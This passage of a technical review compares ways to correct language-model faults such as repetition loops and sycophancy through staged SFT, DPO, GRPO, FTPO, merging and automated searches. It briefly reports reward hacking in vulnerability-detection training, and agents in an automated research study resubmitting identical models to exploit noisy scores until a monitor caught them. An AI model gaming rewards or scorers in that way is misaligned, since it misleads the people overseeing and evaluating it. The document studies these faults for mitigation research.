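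| SFT, then GRPO | 58.4% | 16.3% | 51.3% | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling $\mu$ | 60.8% | 17.9% | 43.3% | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5% | 17.2% | 56.2% | 2,444 |

With the falling $\mu$, the model became much better at mathematics but copied the length of the examples almost exactly, and its MMLU-Pro score ended below that of GRPO alone. A developer who adds an SFT loss to remove a fault therefore risks teaching the model unwanted habits from the examples. The version with token weights kept the gains in mathematics and produced answers less than half as long.

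The last two rows differ in both the schedule and the token weights, so the table can't show which change shortened the answers. The token weights also weaken the SFT loss overall. Since $\phi$ never exceeds 0.25, no token gets a combined weight above 0.025 if the averaging stays the same. The closest check on this is a plain SFT loss with a fixed $\mu$ of 0.02. It brought no improvement, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters as well as the lower weight.

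Experiments with other weightings support that conclusion. In shorter runs, GRPO alone scored 55.0% on AMC, and the token weights raised this to 59.7%. A weighting that favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability lowered the score to 34.4%. Training only on the 5% of tokens where the model was most uncertain gave 58.8% and did better than $\phi$ on AIME 2024. Avoiding very unlikely tokens therefore seems more important than the exact formula.

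That protection can also make faults harder to correct. If the model almost never writes the right token, for example the "No" that should open a reply to a mistaken user, $p$ is tiny and the SFT loss barely trains the model to write it. Examples closer to the model's own style might avoid much of the disruption without such weights. One test on a tool-calling benchmark replaced DeepSeek-R1's examples with those of a weaker model that writes more like the one in training. The score rose from 76.1% to 77.7% for SFT followed by GRPO, and from 77.6% to 78.1% for CHORD with a falling $\mu$, but hardly changed for the version with token weights. The differences are small, but they suggest basing corrections on the model's own responses where possible.

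### Adding pairs instead of a loss

A developer can also leave the DPO loss as it is and add pairs that target the fault to the general dataset. This is a weighted sum too, with one term per dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta, z)$$

where $z$ is one preference pair. If all the weights $\alpha_i$ are 1, the sizes of the datasets determine the balance. With 60,000 general pairs and 1,000 pairs about a fault, the fault accounts for 1.6% of the pairs. Setting $\alpha_i$ to $1/|\mathcal{D}_i|$ gives the two datasets equal weight, but each pair about the fault then counts 60 times as much as a general one, and the model may memorise it.

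Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, let the weights change during training. They first train a separate specialist model on each dataset and record its loss on every pair. Then they train the final model on all the datasets and calculate how far it still is from each specialist:

$$\mathcal{E}_i(z) = \max\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta, z) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_i, z),\ 0\big)$$

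where $\theta_i$ is the specialist for dataset $i$. Datasets with a larger average excess get more weight. Suppose the final model has a loss of 0.50 on the general pairs, where the specialist reached 0.45, and 0.60 on the fault pairs, where the specialist reached 0.20. The excesses are 0.05 and 0.40, so training shifts towards the fault. Once the model matches the specialist on a pair, that pair stops contributing, which keeps DPO from widening the gap further.

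One version of the method changes the weights in the loss, and another changes how many pairs it samples from each dataset. The sampling version uses compute more efficiently, because the weighting version still processes equal numbers of pairs from every dataset, even those whose weight has fallen to nearly zero.

Corrado and colleagues report an average improvement of up to 9.42% over ordinary DPO on the combined data, in tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and coding. These are broad abilities with large datasets, so the result may not hold for a single fault. A specialist trained on 1,000 pairs could reach a loss near zero by memorising them, and the final model would then be trained toward a target that has little to do with the fault. The method also needs an extra training run for each dataset, and it balances DPO losses, which can fall without the fault becoming rarer in generated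 text.

Adding pairs makes the most sense when the general data contains too few examples of the fault. It helps less when DPO itself causes the problem, as it did with InternVL2-8B's unusable responses.

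## Running the methods as successive stages

When DPO, GRPO and a targeted loss run in separate stages, their gradients no longer conflict within an update, but the order of the stages matters. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, and usually gets its reference model and sampled data from that stage too. A later stage can also undo an earlier correction.

### What passes from one stage to the next

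The choice of reference model determines whether a drift penalty preserves an earlier correction or works against it. Suppose an SFT model gives "Wait" a probability of 67% at some position, and a targeted stage lowers it to 21%. If the next stage uses the corrected model as its reference, the penalty starts at zero and resists any return to 67%. If it uses the SFT model instead, the penalty pushes the probability back up from the first update. In *Jais 3*, RLVR follows FTPO without a drift penalty, so only the rewards can discourage a relapse. The developers measured the drift in five of the six models, which ended RLVR at a KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.17 per token from their FTPO versions.

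A correction also changes the data that the next stage samples. FTPO lowered the average loop rate in Jais 3 from 13.8% to 1.2%. If loops were spread randomly across prompts at those rates, the share of groups of 16 responses with at least one loop would drop from 91% to 18%. Fewer responses would waste tokens on loops, but a repetition penalty in the reward would also affect far fewer groups. The true shares during RLVR were probably lower, because RLVR samples at a temperature of 1.0 and the loop tests used 0.1 to 0.6.

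Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more alike. During RLVR, the typical probability of each token that the Jais 3 models sampled rose from 36–61% to 66–94% (a rise in mean log-probability from between −1.02 and −0.49 to between −0.42 and −0.06). A developer who then samples several candidates per prompt for DPO will find fewer clear differences between them, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar responses carry the highest risk of likelihood displacement. This favours running DPO before reinforcement learning, although Jais 3 had no DPO stage, so this order was not tested there.

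### How much SFT to do first

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to find security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, varying the amount of SFT before later stages. More passes through the SFT data consistently helped DPO and ORPO, a preference loss that contains its own SFT term and needs no reference model. But too much SFT limited the gains from GRPO, which Li and colleagues attribute to a loss of exploration. The best SFT checkpoint for DPO can therefore be a poor starting point for GRPO.

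When GRPO rewards only correctness, it gets no reward signal from groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, almost every group of 16 contains both correct and wrong answers. If further SFT makes the model settle on one wrong line of reasoning and its success rate falls to 1%, only about 15% of groups contain both. DPO can still train on a good response from a fixed file of pairs, even if the model would never have sampled it.

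Reinforcement learning can also fail when SFT has not prepared the model for the task. In the conference talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (Labonne, 2026), Maxime Labonne of Liquid AI recommends including examples in the SFT data that resemble the later reinforcement learning tasks. If the model fails to learn a task, the developer may need to add such examples and repeat SFT before trying again. This advice comes from his experience with small models, and the talk includes no experiment that isolates its effect.

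### DPO followed by reinforcement learning in LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking

Liquid AI reduced looping in LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking with two general methods, applied one after the other. After SFT, the model answered about a million prompts six times each, five times with random sampling and once at a temperature of zero, where the developers expected more loops. A jury of language models scored all six answers, and the best became the chosen response.

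Accounts differ slightly on how the rejected response was chosen. According to Labonne, it was the answer with the lowest score, so a looping answer was rejected only if the jury scored it lowest. According to the company's announcement, a looping answer became the rejected response whenever there was one. This stricter rule is safer for a developer copying the method, because a jury might score a long, partly correct answer that ends in a loop above a short wrong one.

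RLVR then sampled new responses from the DPO-trained model, so it could act on the loops that DPO had not removed. Both the repetition penalty and the correctness reward discouraged these loops, since a response that never reached a final answer received no reward for correctness.

SFT had barely reduced looping, even though its data contained no loops. DPO then removed 71% of the remaining loops, and RLVR removed 92% of those left after DPO. These were drops of 10.7 and 4.0 percentage points, but the size of each drop depends on the order of the stages. If each method removed the same share of loops in either order, running RLVR first would have cut the looping rate from 15.0% to 1.2%, and DPO would have removed only another 0.9 points. Liquid AI reports only one order, so we can't tell from its figures which method is more effective against loops.

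A possible shortcut is to train a larger model to avoid loops, then train a small model to imitate it. Labonne suspects that this wouldn't fully solve the problem, because such distillation can resemble SFT, which had only a small effect, but he says it needs experiments.

### Orders used in practice

Two more reports describe longer sequences. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) presents six open models, which the developers of Jais 3 later adapted to Arabic. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained for statistics. The table compares the order of their stages with those above.

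| Model | Order | Stated reason | Evidence about the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Looping answers serve as rejected responses and then cost reward | Loop rates after each stage, in one order |
| Jais 3, all sizes | SFT, FTPO, RLVR on all skills together | A looping response never reaches an answer and can stall an agent | Loop rates after each stage, and a test of RLVR on one skill at a time |
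| K2-Horizon 375B | RL specialists, merging, SFT | SFT fills gaps that tests of the merged model reveal | Developers' account, with public checkpoints |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B and 7B | RL specialists, merging, SFT, FTPO | Extensive training on long tasks makes small models loop | Developers' account, with public checkpoints |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | Mathematics and coding RL in turn, two specialists, merging, distillation | The usual mathematics RL made the model's outputs collapse | A failed attempt with the usual recipe |
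| StatLLaMA | SFT, DPO, light task training | DPO was better and more consistent than GRPO | Comparison of three pipelines |
| Vulnerability detectors | SFT, GRPO | GRPO beat SFT, DPO and ORPO | Comparison of methods and amounts of SFT |

*K2-Horizon* explains several choices by what happened during development. In the 3.7B and 7B models, for example, a coding specialist did better when it started from a model already trained on mathematics. In the 0.9B model, the same kind of mathematics training caused entropy collapse, where a model's token choices lose most of their variety, so the developers alternated between mathematics and coding. These explanations are useful to developers who meet the same problem, but they don't show how well another order would have worked.

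### Why GRPO wins in one pipeline and DPO in another

Zeng and Huang found DPO better and more consistent than GRPO, while Li and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different tasks and data, so neither result necessarily applies to the other study's setting.

For StatLLaMA, Google's Gemini wrote pairs of responses that clearly differed in quality. The small model could learn from these through DPO even if it rarely wrote a good answer itself. GRPO works only if the model produces some good answers and a scorer can recognise them. In the vulnerability experiments, rewarding the model only for classifying the code correctly led to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. A judge that checked whether the model had found the root cause gave a more reliable signal. A poor result with GRPO may therefore come from the reward or the starting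 model, so both are worth checking before replacing the method.

In StatLLaMA, pipelines that started from a base model, which had not learned to follow instructions, failed to develop meaningful statistical reasoning even after extensive instruction tuning, SFT and preference training. The same stages worked when they started from the instruction-tuned version of the model.

### Reinforcement learning on one skill at a time

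If reinforcement learning covers several skills, the developer must also choose whether to train them one after another or mix them in every batch. *Jais 3* compares the two approaches on its 3.7B model. Both runs started from the same FTPO checkpoint and used the same five sets of prompts. Each ran for 200 batches of 128 groups, with 16 responses per group and four updates per batch.

Each batch in the mixed run covered all five skills. The sequential run had 67 batches of instruction following, 22 of diacritization (adding vowel marks to Arabic text), 45 of grammatical analysis, 44 of mathematics and 22 of code. Both runs had the same number of groups for each skill, to within 1%. The table gives scores with full reasoning, averaged over three evaluations. IFEval measures instruction following, and MBPP is a programming test.

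| Benchmark | Before RLVR | Mixed | One skill at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | 97.2 | 87.0 |
| MATH-500 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.9 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| IFEval, English | 84.7 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval, Arabic | 71.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| MBPP | 85.7 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
| Grammatical analysis | 64.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Diacritic errors (lower is better) | 13.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

The sequential run learned instruction following and grammar about as well as the mixed run, and it kept its gains in instruction following through every later stage. It declined mainly in mathematics. The next table shows how three scores changed at each stage.

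| Stage | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Diacritic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −12.0 | −5.7 | 0.0 |
| Diacritization | +0.2 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| Grammatical analysis | −0.8 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Mathematics | +1.5 | +13.1 | −4.6 |
| Code | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

The GSM8K score dropped almost immediately, falling 13 points in the first 30 batches (120 updates). By then the model had trained on 3,840 groups of instruction-following prompts and nothing else. The mixed run took about 90 batches to cover the same number of these groups, and each of its batches also contained mathematics. The later mathematics stage raised the score on the hard AIME problems but recovered only an eighth of the loss on GSM8K.

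The diacritization stage lowered the diacritization error rate, but the grammar stage then raised it again. Most of the increase came from passages where the model changed the text it was supposed to copy, which are scored as entirely wrong. The mathematics stage unexpectedly fixed this and brought the error rate below its earlier minimum, so a stage's topic is a poor guide to which skills it will affect.

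The model may still be able to solve GSM8K problems as well as before. After sequential training, it solved 94.3% when it answered directly but only 87.0% when it reasoned first. Unfinished reasoning or answers in an unexpected format could explain that gap. But its MATH-500 score fell by about six points in both modes, so it may also have lost some ability. The developers didn't measure how many responses ran out of tokens or had answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Recording both after every stage would help distinguish these problems from a loss of skill.

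The mixed run also did slightly better on 25 benchmarks outside the trained skills. With full reasoning, its average change was +1.2 points, compared with −0.1 for the sequential run. But the developers did each run only once and tried only one order of stages, with the longest first. A sequence that began with mathematics might have avoided most of the damage. The developers also tested the mixed run only at the end, so it may have dropped similarly and recovered.

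These results show that general reinforcement learning on a narrow set of prompts can damage an unrelated skill within 120 updates, and that later practice in that skill may not restore it. They aren't evidence against a short targeted stage such as FTPO, which stops early and has anchors.

### Training specialists and combining them

Training a separate model for each skill is another way to keep skills from interfering with each other. For its 375B model, the K2 Team started from one mid-trained model and used reinforcement learning to produce five specialists, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model within minutes.

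*K2-Horizon* gives mainly practical reasons for this choice. In mixed training, some skills can improve at the expense of others, and a failure in one domain can spread quickly. Separate teams can train specialists on different clusters with their own settings. The developers acknowledge that mixed training lets one domain benefit immediately from progress in another, and they plan to work on mixed training later.

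Training separate specialists also allows penalties to differ by domain. The K2 Team subtracted between 0.05 and 0.3 from the reward for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls. This penalty applied to every attempt by the knowledge-work specialist, but only to otherwise successful attempts by the search and tool-use specialists. When every search in a group fails, the rewards are therefore equal and the training discards the group. Penalizing failed searches would have made the rewards differ, so the training would have kept the group and the model would have learned only about the form of its tool calls.

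Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared merging with two alternatives on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. Merging adds a fraction of each specialist's weight changes to the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

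Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, $\theta_i$ is the weights of specialist $i$, and $\lambda$ was 0.6. The first alternative was a single RLVR run on the mixed data. The other was multi-teacher distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialist for each prompt's domain:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_i}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

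The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, along with scores on IFBench (a test of instruction following) and AIME 2026. The specialists row gives each specialist's score in its own domain. The cost includes training the specialists for methods that need them.

| Method | Average, 4B | IFBench, 4B | Average, 8B | IFBench, 8B | AIME 2026, 8B | GPU-hours, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
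| Original model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 14.6 | none |
| Five specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 4,670 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 4,670 |
| Mixed RLVR | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 47.2 | 3,138 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 5,569 |

The three ways of making one model have average scores within 1.4 points of each other, but they differ much more in individual skills. Merging and mixed RLVR did well in mathematics, where training in science and coding also helped. Both lost much of the specialist's gain in instruction following. Distillation kept nearly all of that gain but didn't surpass the specialists on average, since its loss only rewards agreement with them.

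The geometry of the weight changes helps explain what merging loses. The share of specialist $i$'s change that remains in the merged model, measured along the direction of that change, is

$$\lambda\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\langle \tau_j, \tau_i \rangle}{\lVert \tau_i \rVert^2}\right)$$

In the layer that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, the changes for instruction following were almost perpendicular to all the others, so the sum is close to zero and the share is close to 60%. The merged models kept 57% and 66% of the specialist's gain on IFBench, close to that figure.

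A fault correction would probably be weakened in the same way if the developer merged it like a specialist. Suppose a targeted loss moves a good token from 1 point behind a bad one to 0.5 points ahead. If merging keeps 60% of that change, the good token is still 0.1 points behind. In practice the logits wouldn't change in exact proportion, and none of the specialists in this comparison targeted a fault. K2-Horizon's 3.7B and 7B models avoid the problem because FTPO is applied after merging, at full strength.

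In mixed RLVR, progress in instruction following closely tracked the number of instruction-following prompts, because training on the other domains didn't help. A fault equally unrelated to the other training would need a large enough share of the prompts. Distillation preserves such gains better, but it can't remove a fault that the teachers share. Even a sound teacher may give a misleading signal on repetition loops, because text that already repeats makes the teacher likely to continue the repetition too. The useful signal would come mainly at the start of the loop.

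The choice also depends on whether the developer already has the specialists. If so, merging them takes almost no extra compute. If not, mixed RLVR is the lighter option, having used 33–42% less compute than training all five specialists. Distillation suits cases where keeping each specialist's gains matters more than total compute.

### Correcting the fault before or after reinforcement learning

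K2-Horizon applies FTPO last, while Jais 3 applies it before RLVR. In both, FTPO directly follows SFT, which made all six Jais 3 models loop more often. K2-Horizon does its reinforcement learning before that SFT stage. Neither report compares applying FTPO before and after the same reinforcement learning run.

Correcting a fault early helps when it interferes with reinforcement learning, as loops do by using up the token budget. Suppressing the tokens that start loops can also harm useful reasoning, but the Jais 3 results show no sign of serious harm. RLVR after FTPO raised the average on mathematics and coding benchmarks by 23.4 points in the 0.9B model and by 14.8 in the 3.7B model. There was no comparison run without FTPO, so we can't tell whether skipping it would have led to larger gains.

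Loops didn't return during RLVR in Jais 3, but part of the reward penalised repetition. A correction for sycophancy would have no such protection in a stage that rewards only correct mathematics and working code. The developer could mix a few prompts that test for sycophancy into the reinforcement learning data, or correct the fault after that stage.

Evidence from Jais 3 suggests that further training can undo a correction. Its models started from the finished K2-Horizon models, and the 3.7B and 7B versions had already gone through FTPO. After continual pretraining, which trains the model to predict further text, both looped in about 10% of test responses, and SFT raised the rates further. *Jais 3* gives no rate for the starting models on the same test, so some of these loops may have survived the first FTPO stage. Even so, it makes sense to measure the fault again after fine-tuning a corrected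 model.

If a correction comes last, no later stage can undo it or repair its side effects. Zeng and Huang found that the last round of task training had to be extremely light to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. FTPO suits this position because its anchors can use the finished model as the reference, which protects what the model learned from reinforcement learning.

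For faults that waste samples, such as loops, the best-supported order is SFT, then the correction, then reinforcement learning with a penalty for the fault. If the fault doesn't affect the reward, there is less reason to correct it early, and a light correction at the end avoids the risk that reinforcement learning will undo the correction. If loops were corrected early but return after reinforcement learning, the developer can run FTPO again with new examples sampled from the finished model, because it may start looping in different places from the SFT model that produced the old examples.

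## Choosing weights, stopping points and recipes

Whatever the order of the stages, developers have to find some settings by experiment. For a targeted loss, the two most important are the weight of the loss or its anchor, and the stopping point.

### Sweeping one weight

Developers usually fix the general recipe, including its data and learning rate, and train several models that differ only in the weight on the targeted loss. The useful range of weights depends on the lengths and directions of the gradients, which developers can't predict, so the first values should be far apart, for example 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The run with a weight of 0 shows how much the fault declines through general training alone. Developers then count how often the fault appears in new text from each model, measure the model's general ability and plot one against the other.

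If one setting beats another on both fault reduction and general ability, the developer can discard the worse one. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, along which any further reduction in the fault lowers general ability.

Paech and colleagues ran a small sweep of this kind when they varied the target anchor in FTPO. As the anchor weight rose from 0 to 0.05 and then 0.4, the writing improved but more of the banned phrases remained, so all three settings are on the frontier. The run with a margin of 16 is also on the frontier, since it removed the most phrases but damaged the writing most.

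The frontier can therefore include useless models, so the developer needs a limit on acceptable harm, preferably chosen before seeing the results. If writing quality may fall at most one point below the original model's 67.8, only the anchors of 0.05 and 0.4 qualify, and 0.05 removes far more phrases than 0.4. A finer sweep between 0 and 0.05 would then make sense, because quality changes by 28 points across that range and it is unclear where the drop begins.

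### When to stop training

Training length is a second control, because a model usually changes more the longer it trains on the same loss. The number of steps is a poor measure of this change, since each step changes the model more at a higher learning rate. Liquid AI's rule for correcting loops instead measures the progress of the correction, stopping FTPO when 35% of the chosen tokens beat the rejected one. According to gmagazine's summary of the method, learning rates ranged from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and training to the 35% threshold cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%.

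The right threshold depends on the fault. In their main experiments on overused phrases, Paech and colleagues let FTPO continue to 85%, and writing quality barely changed. For loops, Lazaridis and colleagues got excellent results by stopping at 40%, while a full pass through the data ruined the model's mathematical ability. A developer can save the model at 20%, 35%, 50% and 80% and test text from each version. This gives a trade-off curve from one training run, so tuning the stopping point takes less compute than tuning a weight.

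A stopping rule can't replace the anchors, though. Paech and colleagues set the same 95% target for every run in their sweep. In the table, the lead is the average logit of the chosen tokens minus the logit of the rejected token.

| Setting | Training examples used | Growth in the lead | Average change in other logits | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 66% | 5.2 | −0.26 | 67.9 |
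| Margin of 16 | 37% | 8.5 | −0.35 | 19.6 |
| No target anchor | 46% | 5.4 | −3.17 | 39.7 |
| Target anchor eight times as strong | 100% | 2.7 | +0.07 | 69.7 |

The default run and the run without a target anchor widened the lead by almost the same amount, but removing the anchor ruined the writing, which the default run had preserved. Without the anchor, the logits for the rest of the vocabulary moved twelve times as far on average. An equal shift in every logit would be harmless, so the average can't fully explain the damage, but it shows that the run changed much more than the targeted tokens. The run with the strong anchor used all the examples, so for that model the anchor limited the change more than the stopping rule did.

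### A3: an automated search over settings and data

Testing every combination of five weights, five learning rates and five stopping points would take 125 runs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) uses an AI agent for this kind of search. The agent chooses each new setting after seeing the results of the earlier ones. It chooses the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the LoRA adapter size and the mixture of training examples, but the loss is always SFT.

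The process starts from one example of a fault. The agent proposes categories of prompts that might cause the same fault, and a generator writes 20 such prompts and 20 harmless counterparts for each category. For sycophancy, the user wrongly rejects a correct answer in the prompts that might cause the fault, and rightly corrects a mistake in the harmless ones. A model that never changes its answer would fail on the harmless prompts. For a final test, the agent sets aside some categories that differ from the training data.

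The target was a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on general benchmarks, with as few errors on harmless prompts as possible. In 30 rounds on Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent almost reached this target for sycophancy, with 5.3% failures and 1.1% errors on harmless prompts in the held-out categories. On an independent benchmark, the sycophancy rate fell only from 68% to 42%. A developer who tests only on generated prompts could therefore badly underestimate how much of the fault remains. The score on an independent test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%.

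Settings that work well for one model can badly damage another. When Zhang and colleagues applied settings they had manually tuned on Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by filling 85% of the training mixture with ordinary data, but sycophantic failures then fell by just over two points. For such models, the researchers recommend mixing the correction into the original post-training data instead of training a finished model further.

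### An automated search over training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents change the loss as well. For each of ten faults, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and clear room to improve. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a method.
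2. It describes the loss, data and settings in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or training data from a larger model.
4. The method trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model and shares the result with all five agents.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The scoring program also rejected any model that did clearly worse than before in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but this check could detect only large losses.

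### The geometric mean of gaps closed

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over the $n$ benchmarks:

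$$S = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of three gaps scores 0, while one that closes 0.5 of each scores 0.5. An ordinary average would give the first method 0.6 and rank it higher, even though it fails completely on one benchmark. The score is also 0 if any benchmark gets worse.

A search needs several benchmarks, as two tests on prompt injection and jailbreaks show. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. When the agents optimised for one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Three separate jailbreak searches each improved their own benchmark but left the average of the others almost unchanged.

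The geometric mean, however, is extremely sensitive near zero. If the third fraction in the first example rises from 0 to 0.01, the score jumps from 0 to 0.20. A lucky result on the weakest benchmark can therefore move a method far up the ranking, so developers who use this score should also look at the separate fractions.

### Results for ten faults

The table shows the best accepted score that Chen and colleagues report for each fault. The last column lists the main types of training among all proposed methods. "Preference training" here means DPO and similar losses.

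| Fault | Gap closed | Training in the proposed methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Preference training, 100% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | SFT, 90% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | SFT, 94% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | SFT, 59%; preference training, 38% |
| Social bias | 60% | Preference training, 61%; SFT, 34% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | SFT, 96% |
| Power seeking | 41% | Preference training, 95% |
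| Unsupported claims | 40% | SFT, 88% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | SFT, 51%; preference training, 45% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Self-distillation, 98% |

The study reports which type of loss worked best for three faults. For reward hacking it was preference training, the only type the agents proposed. The best method for deception used an ordinary SFT loss, and the best for sycophancy used self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself. For the other faults, the shares show only what the agents tried most often. On jailbreaks and hidden uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference training partway through, after preference training had begun to score better.

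The table is a poor guide to which loss suits which fault. Preference training was the usual choice for both reward hacking and power seeking, yet the results were 96% for reward hacking and 41% for power seeking. The faults were also tested on different models and benchmarks, and a gap may be easier to close on one benchmark than on another. The study provides almost no evidence about GRPO, because only two of its 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, for which 30 minutes on one GPU is too short.

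Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison is uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. For deception, the best human and automated ideas were very similar, as both trained the model to give its own honest answer when a prompt pressured it.

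### How much of the score was luck

Each result in the table is the best of a set of noisy scores (roughly 150 for most faults), so it is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and chance gave each score a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. Real differences between methods reduce this bias but don't remove it. Some agents tried to exploit it by submitting the same model again in the hope of a better score, which the monitor caught in 26 cases.

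A fresh test avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Some of these were more demanding tests than others. The one for deception came from a different dataset, while the one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for.

The researchers took the leading method with the best hidden score and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still helped. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest of the three tests because nobody had used it to choose these methods.

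For two faults, the researchers also ran the Petri test on methods from lower in the ranking.

| Position among accepted methods | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all the improvement of the best one. The later part of each search may have been optimising the benchmarks more than the behaviour, though four methods per fault are too few to be sure. Benchmark scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a typical search. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably stop a search early and use the remaining compute for fresh tests of a few good candidates.

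### Whether the loss or the data mattered more

For sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on the loss and the data. The table shows the largest share of the gap that each search closed.

| What the agents could change | First 150 methods | Whole search |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on unaltered public data | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 2.9% | 4.5% |
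| SFT with a KL term, on any permitted data | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Any permitted loss and data | 23.3% | 26.4% |

Letting the agents write templates and sample new examples from the model didn't improve SFT. Adding a KL term to the loss raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%. The term could act as an anchor on ordinary prompts or as a form of self-distillation. One version from the agents' survey of earlier research makes the model's predictions under pressure match those of a frozen copy that sees the prompt without pressure:

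$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pressure}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the frozen copy gives "No" a probability of 70% and "Actually" 25%. If "No" is the next word in the example, SFT pushes its probability towards 100%, whereas the KL term pushes both words towards their probabilities in the copy. The KL term therefore provides more information at each position and is less likely to change the rest of the model's behaviour.

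The unrestricted search improved the copy as well. Its best method used activation steering, which shifts a model's hidden states in a chosen direction, to make the copy less sycophantic before the model learned from it. This method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score across the three benchmarks was 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap on the third.

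Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data. That is reasonable for this fault, but each search ran only once. When they repeated searches in related tests on the same model, the results differed by more than the gaps they were trying to measure, which were several points wide. The difference between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be chance, though the jump from 4.5% to 18.7% is more convincing. No search combined a free choice of loss with restricted data, so the experiment can't show how much the data matters once the loss is good.

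The result for deception is also evidence against a general rule. The winning method there used only the SFT loss, and its main idea was to train on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, instead of contradicting everything.

### Add-on terms and added complexity

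Most methods combined the main loss with something else. To preserve general ability, 63% of them included a KL penalty or a portion of ordinary training data. Activation steering was used in 24%, and 19% included a penalty on unwanted tokens, like the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues. These shares reflect which additions the agents thought were worthwhile and don't measure how much each one contributed.

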